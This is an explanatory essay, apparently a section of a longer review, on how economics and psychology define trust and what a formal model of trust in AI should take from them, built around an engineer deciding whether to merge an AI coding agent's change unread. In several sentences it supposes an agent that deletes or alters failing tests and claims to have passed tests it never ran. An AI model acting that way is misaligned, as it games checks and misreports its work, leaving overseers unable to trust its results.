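# Defining trust in AI systems: what a formal model should take from economics, psychology and philosophy

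## What a definition of trust in AI has to do

Researchers who study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know when people depend on AI systems, what people think of those systems while depending on them, and whether they are right to depend on them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers had each defined trust for their own purposes, mostly with two people in mind, and AI researchers now borrow from all three. The definitions differ, which matters little in conversation but a good deal in a formal model of trust, meaning a set of defined quantities and rules from which conclusions follow.

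One example shows the difficulty. A software engineer has asked an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on its own once instructed, to change part of her company's product. The agent reports that the change is ready. She can merge it unread, which adds it to the shared code that customers will run. She can also read it first, which takes time, or discard it and do the work herself, which takes longer. Merging it unread saves her most of an afternoon if the change is good, but if it is bad, customers may lose their data and she may spend a weekend on repairs. She cannot tell from the agent's report whether the change is good.

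### Four meanings of "she trusts the agent"

Suppose she merges the change unread and a colleague remarks that she trusts the agent. He may mean her belief that the change probably works. He may mean her attitude towards the agent, a favourable view of it as a helper that rests on her beliefs but includes some feeling. He may mean her willingness to let her own results depend on what the agent did. Or he may mean only the act of merging the change. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar range of things people might mean when they say they trust an AI tool, from believing that it performs well, to believing that it is in some way sincere, to simply using it.

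The division into four comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on automation. It sorted existing definitions of trust using a scheme that the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein had developed for behaviour in general. In this scheme, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because defining trust as behaviour would confuse the effects of trust with those of workload or of the operator's confidence in her own skill.

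Each step in the chain can fail to lead to the next. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but do not have the time to engage it. The engineer may think well of the agent and intend to merge its changes unread, then find that a company rule requires a review. She may also think poorly of it and merge its changes unread anyway because the release is tonight. Her willingness depends on the risk she sees as well as on her attitude. In *Trust Us*, a short paper that tries to join the two most cited definitions in the field, people form an intention by weighing their attitude against perceived risk. With the same attitude, the engineer might merge a change to the help pages unread but hold back a change to the payment code.

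Researchers have never agreed on whether trust is a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. McKnight and Chervany reviewed sixty articles and books in *The Meanings of Trust* (1996) and found that most defined trust as an expectation or belief, while a large number defined it as behaviour. Thirty-six of the sixty used more than one category of definition. Ashoori and Weisz, in *In AI We Trust?* (2019), still listed whether trust is an attitude, an intention or a behaviour as a major inconsistency in the literature.

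Two studies can therefore give opposite answers about trust and both be right. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 49,000 developers, in which use of AI tools had gone up and trust in them had gone down. A researcher who defines trust as the act of relying on a tool would conclude from the same answers that trust had risen. Similarly, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how far people relied on an AI system but had no significant effect on their trust in it. In another survey of software professionals, summarised by Google Cloud (2025), 90% of respondents used AI at work, but only 24% had "a lot" or "a great deal" of trust in it, and 30% had little or none. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) calls this a "trust paradox", but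 the results conflict only if using a tool and trusting it are the same thing.

Some research on coding assistants equates trust with acceptance, measuring it by how often developers accept the code an assistant suggests. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object that acceptance has other causes, including time pressure, the task, and what happens if the code is wrong. They also searched 2,670 recent articles from leading software engineering venues and found that 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract, and three of those defined it.

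### The basic terms

The engineer in the example is the trustor, the one who trusts, and the agent is the trustee, the one she may or may not trust.

Reliance is acting on the supposition that something will do what is needed, whatever one feels or believes about it. The idea comes from the philosopher Richard Holton, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts. To rely on an event, a person need only plan around the supposition that it will happen, even if she doubts it will. The engineer relies on the change once she has merged it and starts building the next feature on it, even if she is uneasy.

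Trustworthiness is the property of a trustee that makes trust in it well placed. A coding agent that writes sound changes is trustworthy for that job even if nobody at the company lets it merge anything.

Vulnerability means being open to a loss if the trustee does not do what the trustor expects. The engineer is most vulnerable when she merges the agent's change without reading it. She is less vulnerable when she reads it first, though she may still miss something, and she is not vulnerable to the agent at all when she writes the code herself. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes risk a prerequisite of trust in AI. If the engineer runs the agent on a copy of the code that she will delete in an hour, a bad result does her no harm, so the question of trust does not arise.

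The engineer distrusts the agent if she has, say, caught it deleting tests that its code had failed, now expects more of the same, and keeps it away from anything important. Distrust is more than the absence of trust, since a new colleague who has never seen the agent at work neither trusts nor distrusts it. It is also more than a decision not to rely on the agent, since the engineer may write the change herself because she wants to learn that part of the code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who must rely on someone they distrust still try to keep a safe distance. The engineer would be doing this if her manager ordered her to use the agent and she cut its permissions to the minimum. Lee and See use "distrust" differently, for any trust that falls short of what a machine can do. By their definition, an engineer who has only moderate trust in an excellent agent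 distrusts it, whereas in the philosophers' sense she trusts it, though less than it merits.

### Four tests

A definition of trust should fit the cases that nobody disputes. It should count an engineer as trusting an AI agent when she knows the consequences of failure but merges its change to the payment code unread because she expects it to work, and not when she rewrites the change because she expects it to break something. A definition can also be too broad. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", which is evidence against any definition that reduces trust to expecting regular behaviour. Disputed cases should carry less weight. For example, parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting misuse, hoping the gesture will make the child more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic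 trust, and leaving it out of a definition is a choice that others may reasonably disagree with.

A definition should also keep trust apart from reliance and from trustworthiness. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have to rely on a system that she does not trust highly. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their human teachers more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person. Most philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, though they disagree about where the distinction lies. Trust is easier to distinguish from trustworthiness, but researchers still confuse the two. According to Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, computer scientists tend to treat trust as a set of properties of the system, such as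 fairness or robustness, that they can measure and optimise. Such a score may describe the agent well, but it cannot be the engineer's trust, because it would be the same if she had never heard of the agent.

A good definition of trust lets a researcher work out what she would observe if someone trusted an AI system and what she would observe if they didn't. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, acknowledges that such records document what users say next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A log of merged code changes has the same limit. It may show that an engineer merged an agent's change within seconds, but that fits confidence, a deadline and carelessness equally well. Anyone who defines trust as a belief therefore needs further evidence, such as what odds the engineer gives, when asked, that the code works,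 whether she reads less of this agent's code than of an unfamiliar agent's, and whether she still merges it unread when she has time to review it.

The requirement that trust be observable is in tension with the requirement that it be distinct from reliance. Trust is easiest to observe when it is defined as the act of relying on a system, because a log is enough evidence, but it is then no longer distinct from reliance. Defining trust as a private feeling keeps the two distinct but gives researchers little to observe. A definition can meet both requirements by treating trust as something in the trustor's mind and adding a prediction of what she will do when the stakes, the time and the alternatives are known. Questionnaire answers and behaviour often diverge, so such a prediction can turn out false, which makes it worth testing.

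Finally, the definition must allow trust to be mistaken. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. If we use the word "trust" only when the trustee deserves it, we have to say that the crew did not trust the system, and we have no simple explanation for why they left it alone. Trust can also be justified, because it rests on good evidence, even when the trustee is not trustworthy. Baltes and colleagues describe someone whose trust is based on performance reports that turn out to be forged. Similarly, if the agent has a long record of sound changes, the engineer had good reason to trust it even if this change exposes customers' passwords. People can also be wrong to withhold trust, as were the paper mill operators in Lee and See's review who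 rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

### What a formal model adds and what it costs

A definition in words can pass these tests and still have gaps that appear only when someone tries to calculate with it. For example, "she trusts the agent" doesn't specify what she trusts it to do or what she stands to lose. A formula has a term for each of these, so it is easy to see when one hasn't been specified.

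The larger gain from a formal definition is that it has consequences nobody wrote into it. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023), for example, represents a person's uncertainty about an AI agent as probabilities over several possible versions of it. Her trust depends on the resulting probability that the agent will fulfil a "contract", meaning the behaviour she counts on. When new evidence favours versions that would fulfil the contract, her trust rises, so the model needs no separate rule for how trust grows. Because trust is tied to a probability, she can also compare the expected value of accepting the agent's decision with that of refusing it. If the engineer sees the agent run the full set of tests before it reports, a careful agent becomes more probable and merging looks better than it did. If engineers who had watched the tests run grew no more confident, that would count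 against the model, or at least against the assumption about what the tests reveal, whereas a looser definition could always accommodate the result.

Defining trust as a likelihood of success leaves out some cases. It has no obvious place for parents who lend the car expecting trouble, or for the sense of having been wronged that people feel when a friend lets them down. Kearns (2023), in *Contextual Trust*, takes up the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's point that a rich account of trust will fit some kinds of trust and miss others, while an account broad enough for all of them risks explaining very little. McKnight and Chervany concluded that narrow definitions lose too much of the word's meaning, and proposed six related concepts in place of one. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues object that trust grows out of interactions among users, developers, legal norms and social expectations, which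 no single technical measure captures.

These objections would defeat a formula meant to define "trust" in every use of the word. They are weaker against a model of one engineer, one agent and one change, provided its author states which cases it leaves out. If the model were made broader, it would lose the implications that made it worth writing.

The work then has a natural order. The modeler first collects the definitions from economics, psychology and philosophy, applies the four tests to them, and looks for what they share. She specifies who trusts whom, with what task and under which conditions, and writes the shared parts as a formula. She then adds the trustor's choice between relying and checking, and a way to represent uncertainty and learning. She decides whether motive and betrayal belong in the model only after these steps, and then tests the model against what people do.

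## How economists define trust

Economists were late to study trust. In the textbook model of perfect competition, every buyer and seller has all the relevant information, so nobody can cheat and trust is unnecessary. In *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, Furlong traces economists' interest in trust to the study of transaction costs, which are what people spend on gathering information, bargaining and enforcing agreements. Oliver Williamson, the economist most closely associated with that work, assumed that some traders will deceive others when they can profit from it, and that identifying them is expensive. Traders who trust each other avoid part of this expense, just as an engineer who trusts a coding agent saves the time it would take to read its code.

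### Trust as a probability

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave a widely cited definition in *Trust: Making and Breaking Cooperative Relations* (1988), a collection he edited. He defined trust as a particular level of the subjective probability that another agent will perform a particular action. A subjective probability is a person's own degree of belief, from 0 to 1, so one engineer may put the probability that a coding agent will perform the action at 0.6 and another at 0.9. Gambetta also required that the trustor form the belief before she can monitor the action, or regardless of whether she can, and that the action affect what she does. An engineer meets both conditions when she decides whether to merge a change she has not read.

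The definition combines two ideas that a model has to separate. The first is that trust is the number itself, so everyone trusts everyone to some degree. The second is that we trust someone when the number is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. An engineer who gives the agent 0.7 trusts it equally in the first sense whatever she is working on, but whether she trusts it in the second sense depends on whether 0.7 is high enough for the task.

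In *Trust as a Commodity*, a chapter in Gambetta's collection, the economist Partha Dasgupta also uses probabilities. He considers a customer who does not know whether a salesman is honest and assigns a probability to it. He sets aside phrases such as "I trust your family is well", in which the speaker takes no risk. He also distinguishes a person's general trustworthiness, which is a matter of character, from whether one can trust that person on a given occasion, which also depends on incentives. For example, an honest salesman may still lie if the commission is large enough.

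Dasgupta's later paper *A Matter of Trust* ties trust to correct expectations about whether people will keep their promises. Requiring these expectations to be correct is a problem because it excludes mistaken trust, such as that of the Royal Majesty's crew.

The definition in Bauer's *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness* (2014) avoids this. Bauer, a political scientist, defines trustworthiness as the objective probability that the trustee will do what the trustor prefers, and trust as the trustor's estimate of that probability. If 95% of an agent's changes work and an engineer believes that 70% do, her trust is lower than the agent's trustworthiness. Critics have objected that trust seems to need some risk, and a person who is completely certain sees none. Bauer answers that the risk remains because the person's expectation may be wrong.

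Bauer's definition is also very broad, since it allows a person to trust a car or a die. That makes it useful for research on AI, because researchers can ask how far an engineer trusts a coding agent without first settling whether the agent has a mind. But the definition fits poorly with the evidence that people find "I trust the moon" odd to say.

### Trust as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman, who borrowed his method from economics, was more interested in the decision to trust than in the belief behind it. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), he treated placing trust as giving someone else control of resources without a guarantee. *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) retells Coleman's example of a Norwegian shipowner who needed money to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. A banker at Hambros in London agreed by telephone to lend him £200,000.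 They signed no contract, so the bank could rely only on the shipowner's intention to repay and the banker's belief that he was honest and able to repay.

Coleman described such a decision as a bet. Let p be the probability that the trustee performs, G what the trustor gains if he does, and L what she loses if he does not. She gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so trusting has a positive expected value when

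pG > (1 − p)L.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's condition:

p/(1 − p) > L/G.

The left side is the odds that the trustee performs, and the right side is the ratio of the loss to the gain. Solving for p gives p > L/(G + L).

Suppose that merging a change unread saves the engineer 2 hours if it works and leads to 5 hours of repairs if it does not. The odds that it works must then be better than 5 to 2, so p must exceed 5/7, or about 0.71. At p = 0.8 she expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 hours, and at p = 0.7 she expects to lose 0.1 hours. The threshold falls to 0.2 for a mistake on a help page that takes half an hour to repair, and rises to about 0.95 for a mistake in the payment code that takes 40 hours. If her belief about the agent stays at p = 0.8 in all three cases, she should merge the first two changes unread but not the third.

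The gains and losses are relative to what she would otherwise have done, which here means doing the work without relying on the agent. They are measured in utility, or how much an outcome matters to her, so an hour of repairs on a Sunday may count for more than an hour saved on a Tuesday. She must also have a choice. Furlong cites the economist Edward Lorenz, who argued that we do not need trust to explain why people take risks they cannot avoid. If a manager orders the engineer to merge everything the agent writes, she may be able to use the condition to judge whether the order is a good one, but it does not explain her behaviour.

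Humphrey and Schmitz's 1996 extension, which Furlong also gives, subtracts the cost of safeguards, S, from the gain, so that trusting is worthwhile when (G − S)p > (1 − p)L. Suppose the engineer spends half an hour on a backup that cuts the loss from 5 hours to 2. The threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.57, so she can rely on an agent in which she has less confidence. The formula slightly overstates the backup's benefit because it subtracts S only when the change works, although she spends the half hour either way. Subtracting it in both cases gives a threshold of about 0.63.

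### Why a trustee might perform

Coleman's condition takes p as given. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, try to derive part of p from the trustee's incentives.

In the Assurance Game, which Furlong takes from Dasgupta and the economist Jean-Philippe Platteau, two traders choose at the same time whether to be honest or to cheat. Each gets 20 if both are honest and 10 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 15 and the honest trader gets 5. If p is the probability that the other trader is honest, the expected value of honesty is 20p + 5(1 − p) and that of cheating is 15p + 10(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/2, so a trader should be honest when she thinks the other is more likely than not to be honest. Platteau takes p as the measure of trust. Two traders who would both prefer mutual honesty may still cheat each other because neither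 expects the other to be honest.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is harsher, because each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In Furlong's version, a suspect whose partner stays silent serves three months if he confesses and a year if he does not. If both confess, they serve eight years each. Repetition can change the result. Suppose the two suspects face this choice indefinitely, and each announces that he will stay silent until the other confesses, then confess in every later round. If the other does as he announced, a suspect who confesses now serves nine months less in this round but seven years more in every later one. Trust here is the degree to which one suspect believes that the other will do as he announced.

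Dasgupta concluded that trust between people needs repeated encounters and some memory of them, and that honesty is meaningful only if it requires some sacrifice. He treated reputation as an asset that people invest in. The engineer and her coding agent meet repeatedly, and she remembers its failures. It is less clear whether the agent loses anything when it fails. The company that sells it can lose customers, so some of the incentives in a model of trust in AI may apply to the developer rather than the system.

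### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published an experiment in 1995 that became the standard way to study trust with real money. Two strangers in separate rooms, a sender and a receiver, each get $10. The sender chooses how much of her $10 to pass to the receiver, and the experimenter triples that amount. The receiver then chooses how much of the tripled sum to return. If she sends all $10 and he returns $15, she leaves with $15 and he leaves with $25.

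The sender and receiver play once and never learn who the other is, so a receiver who cares only about money returns nothing. A sender who foresees this sends nothing. Each then leaves with $10, although they could have had $40 between them.

Only two of the 32 senders in the first version of the experiment sent nothing, and five sent everything. The 32 senders sent an average of $5.16 and got back $4.66. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin later combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants in *Trust Games: A Meta-Analysis* (2011). On average, senders passed on about half of their money, and receivers returned about 37% of what was available to them. When the money sent is tripled, a 37% return gives senders $1.11 for each dollar they send, so trusting strangers earned them a small profit.

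Researchers often treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, but it depends on much more than the sender's belief about the receiver. Suppose she thinks he will either split the tripled sum equally or keep it all. For each dollar she sends, she gains 50 cents if he splits the money and loses the dollar if he keeps it. By Coleman's condition, she should send money if p, the probability that he splits it, exceeds 2/3. The same condition applies to every dollar, so someone who cared only about her expected winnings would send either everything or nothing. Yet 25 of the 32 senders chose an amount in between.

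Senders who pass on $5 in a trust game may have different reasons. One may be almost sure the receiver will return money but dislike risk, while another may expect little back and send the $5 as a gift. In an experiment published in 2004, the economist James Cox estimated how much of the sending was due to generosity by having some senders play a version in which the receiver could not return anything. They still sent $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the ordinary game. On these figures, senders would have given about 60% of the money without expecting any of it back.

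Experimenters have found no clear relation between people's taste for risk, measured by their choices between gambles, and the amounts they send, perhaps because people know the odds in a laboratory gamble but not the odds that a stranger will be honest. Senders may also feel that they ought to show trust, or mind being let down by a person more than losing the same sum by chance. Even a sender who thinks only of her return has to guess whether the receiver will give anything back and, if so, how much. Asking senders what they expect would give a closer measure of trust in Gambetta's sense, and Bauer reports that people seem able to express simple expectations as probabilities.

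*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic objection that game models, including the trust game, confuse trust with cooperation, which is one of its effects. A researcher who counts cooperative moves as trust cannot test whether trust increases cooperation, because more trust would then mean more cooperation by definition.

People can also cooperate without much trust. A player following the Tit-for-Tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. She has to check that move every round, which in real life takes time and effort. Two such players may cooperate without a break while watching each other closely. A player who has stopped checking would have the same record of cooperation, but most people would say she trusts her partner more. Perret and colleagues therefore measure trust by the reduction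 in checking. An engineer who merges every change the agent writes, but only after reading each line, is like the Tit-for-Tat player.

### Williamson's objection

Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, attacked the whole approach. Coleman had called the Hambros loan an act of trust and then explained it as a good bet. Williamson thought the bet explained the loan completely. The bank knew the shipowner better than other lenders did, which in Coleman's terms gave the banker grounds for a high p, and it had the best prospect of future business from him, which raised G. For example, if the loan alone would have earned £10,000, the banker needed to be more than 95% sure of repayment, but if later business brought the gain to £50,000, more than 80% was enough. Once we know this, Williamson argued, adding that the banker trusted the shipowner is "redundant at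 best and can be misleading". It may mislead because "trust" suggests something warmer than a calculation.

Williamson also called calculative trust "a contradiction in terms". As Cohen reconstructs his position, someone who really trusts another person doesn't monitor them, is forgiving, and considers the relationship as a whole rather than each dealing separately. Williamson reserved real trust for family, friends and lovers. In his view, an engineer who merges a change because 0.8 is more than 0.71 is only taking a sensible risk.

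Some critics find the definition too calculating. Bauer gives the usual reply, that a subjective probability assumes nothing about how a person formed the belief, and adds that people's estimates may be systematically biased. Coleman's condition applies whether the engineer arrived at 0.8 because she counted the agent's past failures or because its reports sound confident.

This shows that trust as a probability need not come from cold calculation, but not that the word "trust" adds anything to the other words. Cohen argues that even if the banker had followed a gut feeling, by Gambetta's and Coleman's definitions he would still have held only an expectation that made the risk worth taking.

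Craswell (1993) offers a better defence in *On the Uses of "Trust"*, a comment on Williamson's article. In Furlong's summary, economists can use "trust" as a label for a class of behaviour and then use probabilities to explain that behaviour. Explaining the behaviour does not make the label redundant. "Trust" can still distinguish the banker's loan, where the risk comes from what a trustee will do, from a bet on the weather.

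Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, concede that Williamson would be right if trust were only a probability, but argue that it also includes the beliefs the probability is based on. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from his son's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than the probability that the boy will assault her, because he needs something to base an expectation on.

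Similarly, the engineer may give the agent 0.6 because she thinks it does not understand the database, or because she suspects that it alters tests to make its code pass. In both cases, Coleman's condition implies that she should not merge the change unread. But in the first case she might give the agent an easier task, and in the second she would stop it from editing the tests.

Others accept much of Williamson's argument but deny that calculation drives out trust. James (2014) argues in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too* that a person can calculate whether to trust someone and still be open to betrayal, provided we distinguish risk from uncertainty. Cohen separates what trust is from people's reasons for trusting. He defines trusting someone as relying on that person's commitment, which one may do for commercial reasons. Two firms may both go without a contract, one because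 its partner has given its word and the other because its partner stands to profit from cooperating anyway. An observer would see no difference, but by Cohen's definition only the first firm trusts its partner. It is unclear whether a coding agent can make such a commitment, so the definition might exclude the engineer's case.

Coleman's arithmetic is correct despite Williamson's objection. But the objection means that a model containing only p, G and L is a model of betting on an agent. Anyone who wants to call it a model of trust should say how trust differs from betting.

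### What economics gives a model and what it leaves out

A formal model can take outcomes and incentives from economics, and a decision rule from Coleman's condition. The rule predicts that engineers who put the agent's chances at 0.8 will merge changes to the payment code less readily than changes to the help pages. If they merged both equally readily, either they would be ignoring the stakes or the modeler would have misjudged what they stood to lose.

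The condition does not specify where p comes from. It also requires the engineer to have a value for p, and she may have no idea what value to choose when the agent is unfamiliar. Furlong notes that the economic approach assumes both that people can attach a probability to any event and that this single number captures every belief relevant to the decision.

Some trusting behaviour may not rest on an estimate at all. Furlong borrows an example from the economist Shaun Hargreaves-Heap, in which drivers at a junction give way to traffic from the right. Each driver's choice depends on what she thinks the others expect, and their expectations depend in turn on her. More calculation would not settle who goes first, so the drivers rely on a shared rule. Similarly, an engineer may merge the agent's changes unread because everyone on her team does, without ever asking how likely the changes are to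 work. She could still use Coleman's condition to judge whether the habit is a good one, but the condition would not explain how she acquired it.

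## How psychologists define trust

While economists ask when trusting benefits the trustor, psychologists have focused more on her state of mind before she acts, what caused it, and why two people with the same evidence can trust the same trustee to different degrees.

### From a trait to a relationship

In 1967 the psychologist Julian Rotter defined trust as an expectation that one can rely on what other people or groups say, promise or write. His questionnaire asked about people in general. One item was "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises", and another recommended caution with strangers until they have shown they deserve trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, point out that such a scale measures something like a personality trait that a person carries from one situation to the next.

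Lee and See report that when people answered Rotter's questionnaire twice, seven months apart, their two scores correlated at 0.56. Trusting people were no more gullible than others, and in one study they were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. People who tend to trust machines may likewise be better at noticing when they fail. In an experiment with automation of constant reliability, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53% of its failures, while low scorers noticed 19%.

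A trait belongs to the trustor alone, so it cannot explain why an engineer merges one agent's changes unread but checks every line of another's. Lee and See also cite research that found no reliable relationship between people's general trust in others and their trust in a particular person. Mayer and colleagues therefore kept Rotter's trait, which they called the propensity to trust, as one cause of trust, and defined trust as something one specific party has towards another. Propensity matters most when the trustor knows nothing about the trustee. In her first week with a new agent, the engineer has little else to base her trust on, but after 200 changes she can judge the agent by its record.

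### Willingness to be vulnerable

Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor is willing because she expects the other party to do a particular thing that matters to her, and her willingness does not depend on whether she can monitor or control them.

Willingness is a state of mind, and an engineer who is willing to merge a change unread takes no risk until they merge it. Mayer and colleagues regarded vulnerability as their main addition to Gambetta's definition. Because their definition involves expecting a particular action, they insisted that the question "Do you trust them?" must specify what the person is trusted to do.

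The words about monitoring mean that the trustor's willingness must not depend on checking, even if she is able to check. Suppose the engineer merges the agent's changes unread because an automatic test system would block any bad one. She may be trusting only the test system, not the agent. Mayer and colleagues give a similar example, in which an employee does not trust a colleague but cooperates with him because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming the employee. The employee's cooperation is not a sign of trust, because he sees little risk.

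They also distinguished trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees more willing to bring him bad news. Similarly, an engineer may not trust an agent because she is certain it will skip the slow tests. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party. The definition covers only a trustee whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition", a condition that causes problems when the trustee is an AI system.

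### Causes of trust and trust itself

Earlier authors had proposed up to ten qualities that make people trust someone. Mayer and colleagues reduced these to ability, benevolence and integrity, and noted that Aristotle had named a similar set for public speakers. Ability is skill in a specific area. Benevolence is how far the trustor believes the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is her perception that the trustee follows principles she finds acceptable.

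In their model, how much the trustor trusts depends on her propensity to trust and on her perceptions of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. She takes the risk if her trust is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation. The outcome changes those three perceptions, which affect how much she trusts next time.

The engineer's high opinion of the agent's skill is therefore a cause of her trust, and merging the change is a result of it. The trust itself is only the willingness that links the two. The model also separates the causes from each other. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor. The employee may not admit mistakes to a brilliant, principled manager who has no attachment to them, because that manager may use the information in the company's interest. A kind manager who does not understand office politics may damage the employee's career while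 trying to help.

The separation also matters after a failure. Suppose the agent misreads the database and makes a change that breaks the product. The engineer will think less of its ability, but perhaps only for database work, since ability is specific to an area. If the agent had instead claimed to pass tests it never ran, she would have reason to doubt its reports on every task. If both failures did the same damage to customers, a model in which outcomes change trust directly would treat them alike, unless it had an added rule to distinguish them.

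The comparison of trust with risk resembles Coleman's condition, in which the engineer merges if her p exceeds L/(G + L). Like Coleman's threshold, perceived risk in Mayer and colleagues' model excludes the trustee and covers only the possible gains and losses that arise from the rest of the situation. But Mayer and colleagues give no units for trust or risk. The engineer can compare her p with Coleman's threshold, which was 0.71 for an ordinary change, but if she rates her trust at 5 out of 7 and the risk at 4 out of 7, she has not shown that her trust exceeds the risk.

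There is better evidence that propensity to trust and perceived trustworthiness affect trust than that they affect other outcomes only through trust. In a 2007 meta-analysis by Jason Colquitt and colleagues, which Costa summarises in *Trust in Organizations*, both affected trust, but they also affected other outcomes independently of trust. For example, an engineer who thinks an agent is capable may give it more work simply because that is efficient. A modeler who attributed all the extra work to trust would overestimate the effect of trust.

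### Willingness and expectation together

In 1998 Denise Rousseau, Sim Sitkin, Ronald Burt and Colin Camerer, looking for a definition that several disciplines could share, defined trust as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) treats this state as two connected processes, the willingness to accept vulnerability and the positive expectations. Costa describes a growing consensus that trust has these two components.

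The wording is close to that of Mayer and colleagues, but they treat the expectation as a basis for trust, while the two-component reading makes it part of trust. Suppose an engineer thinks the agent's change will very probably work but is unwilling to merge it unread. Mayer and colleagues would say that she does not trust the agent with this change, while on the two-component reading she has one of the two components of trust. Either choice can work in a model, but a modeler who treats the expectation as both a part of trust and a cause of it counts it twice.

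Rousseau and colleagues' definition also refers to expectations about another's "intentions or behaviour". This makes it easier to apply to AI, because an engineer can expect good behaviour from a coding agent without deciding whether it intends anything.

### Trust from thought and trust from feeling

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, distinguished two kinds of trust by their foundations. Cognition-based trust rests on evidence that someone is reliable and competent. Affect-based trust rests on an emotional bond, including the belief that each person cares about the other's welfare. He surveyed 194 managers and professionals, asking each about a specific colleague. Some items concerned the colleague's track record and professionalism, and others asked, for example, whether both would feel a loss if one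 of them were transferred.

The two kinds of trust correlated at 0.63, so managers who had one usually had the other, but each was more strongly related to a different factor. Supervisors' ratings of the colleague's performance correlated at 0.40 with cognition-based trust and at 0.18 with affect-based trust. How often the two people interacted correlated at 0.19 with cognition-based trust and at 0.39 with affect-based trust. This is reasonable evidence for two kinds of trust, although correlations from a single survey cannot show whether one causes the other. McAllister thought that people usually need some evidence of reliability before they form a bond, and that the bond can later survive the loss of that evidence. An engineer who has grown fond of an agent might then keep merging its changes after its record has worsened.

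McAllister also asked managers how closely they monitored the colleague and how often they prepared a backup plan. He could not statistically distinguish their answers from low cognition-based trust, so he dropped the measure. This gives some support to Perret and colleagues' proposal to measure trust by the reduction in checking, but the support is limited because the same managers reported both their trust and their monitoring.

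*Trust and distrust in organizations* (Kramer, 1999) contrasts accounts of trust as rational choice with relational accounts, which add people's ties to each other and to the groups they belong to. This contrast is related to the division between thought and feeling, but broader. In the rational accounts, as *Normal acts of irrational trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) describes them, trust grows slowly through carefully considered good experiences and collapses after an unexpected breach. An engineer who updates her estimate after each merge fits that description. A relational account is needed to explain why an engineer might merge code without reading it because her team does, and because reading every line would look like a slight to the colleague who set up the agent.

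### Trust in automation as an attitude

Lee and See adapted this research to machines. They defined trust as the trustor's attitude that an agent will help her achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They used "agent" to mean a person or an automated system that acts on her behalf.

Lee and See argued that people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information, a division Lee had published with Neville Moray in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Lee and See matched these with ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively. For an engineer deciding whether to trust a coding agent, performance is the share of the agent's past changes that worked.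 Process is whether it runs the tests and reads the surrounding code before it edits, and purpose is whether its developer built it for unsupervised changes or only for drafts.

People use one kind of information to infer another. If the engineer learns how the agent searches the code, she can guess where it will fail. Lee and See argue that trust with several bases is more stable than trust with one, which helps explain why trust in automation is sometimes robust and sometimes fragile. For example, an engineer who knows only that the agent's last 30 changes worked has no way to interpret a failure on the 31st.

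Lee and See doubted that people calculate their trust as Williamson described. People reason from evidence, but they also judge by category and reputation and respond with feeling. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. Lee and See considered feeling the strongest of these influences.

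The two most cited definitions in research on trust in AI are those of Lee and See and of Mayer and colleagues, and *Trust Us* tries to combine them. Lee and See's definition is widely used, probably for practical reasons. It allows the trustee to be a machine, so researchers don't first have to show that an AI system has volition. It separates trust from reliance, so an experimenter can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a log. And designers can act on all three of its bases of trust, for example by showing users an agent's error rate or explaining what it is for.

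### What changes between attitude and willingness

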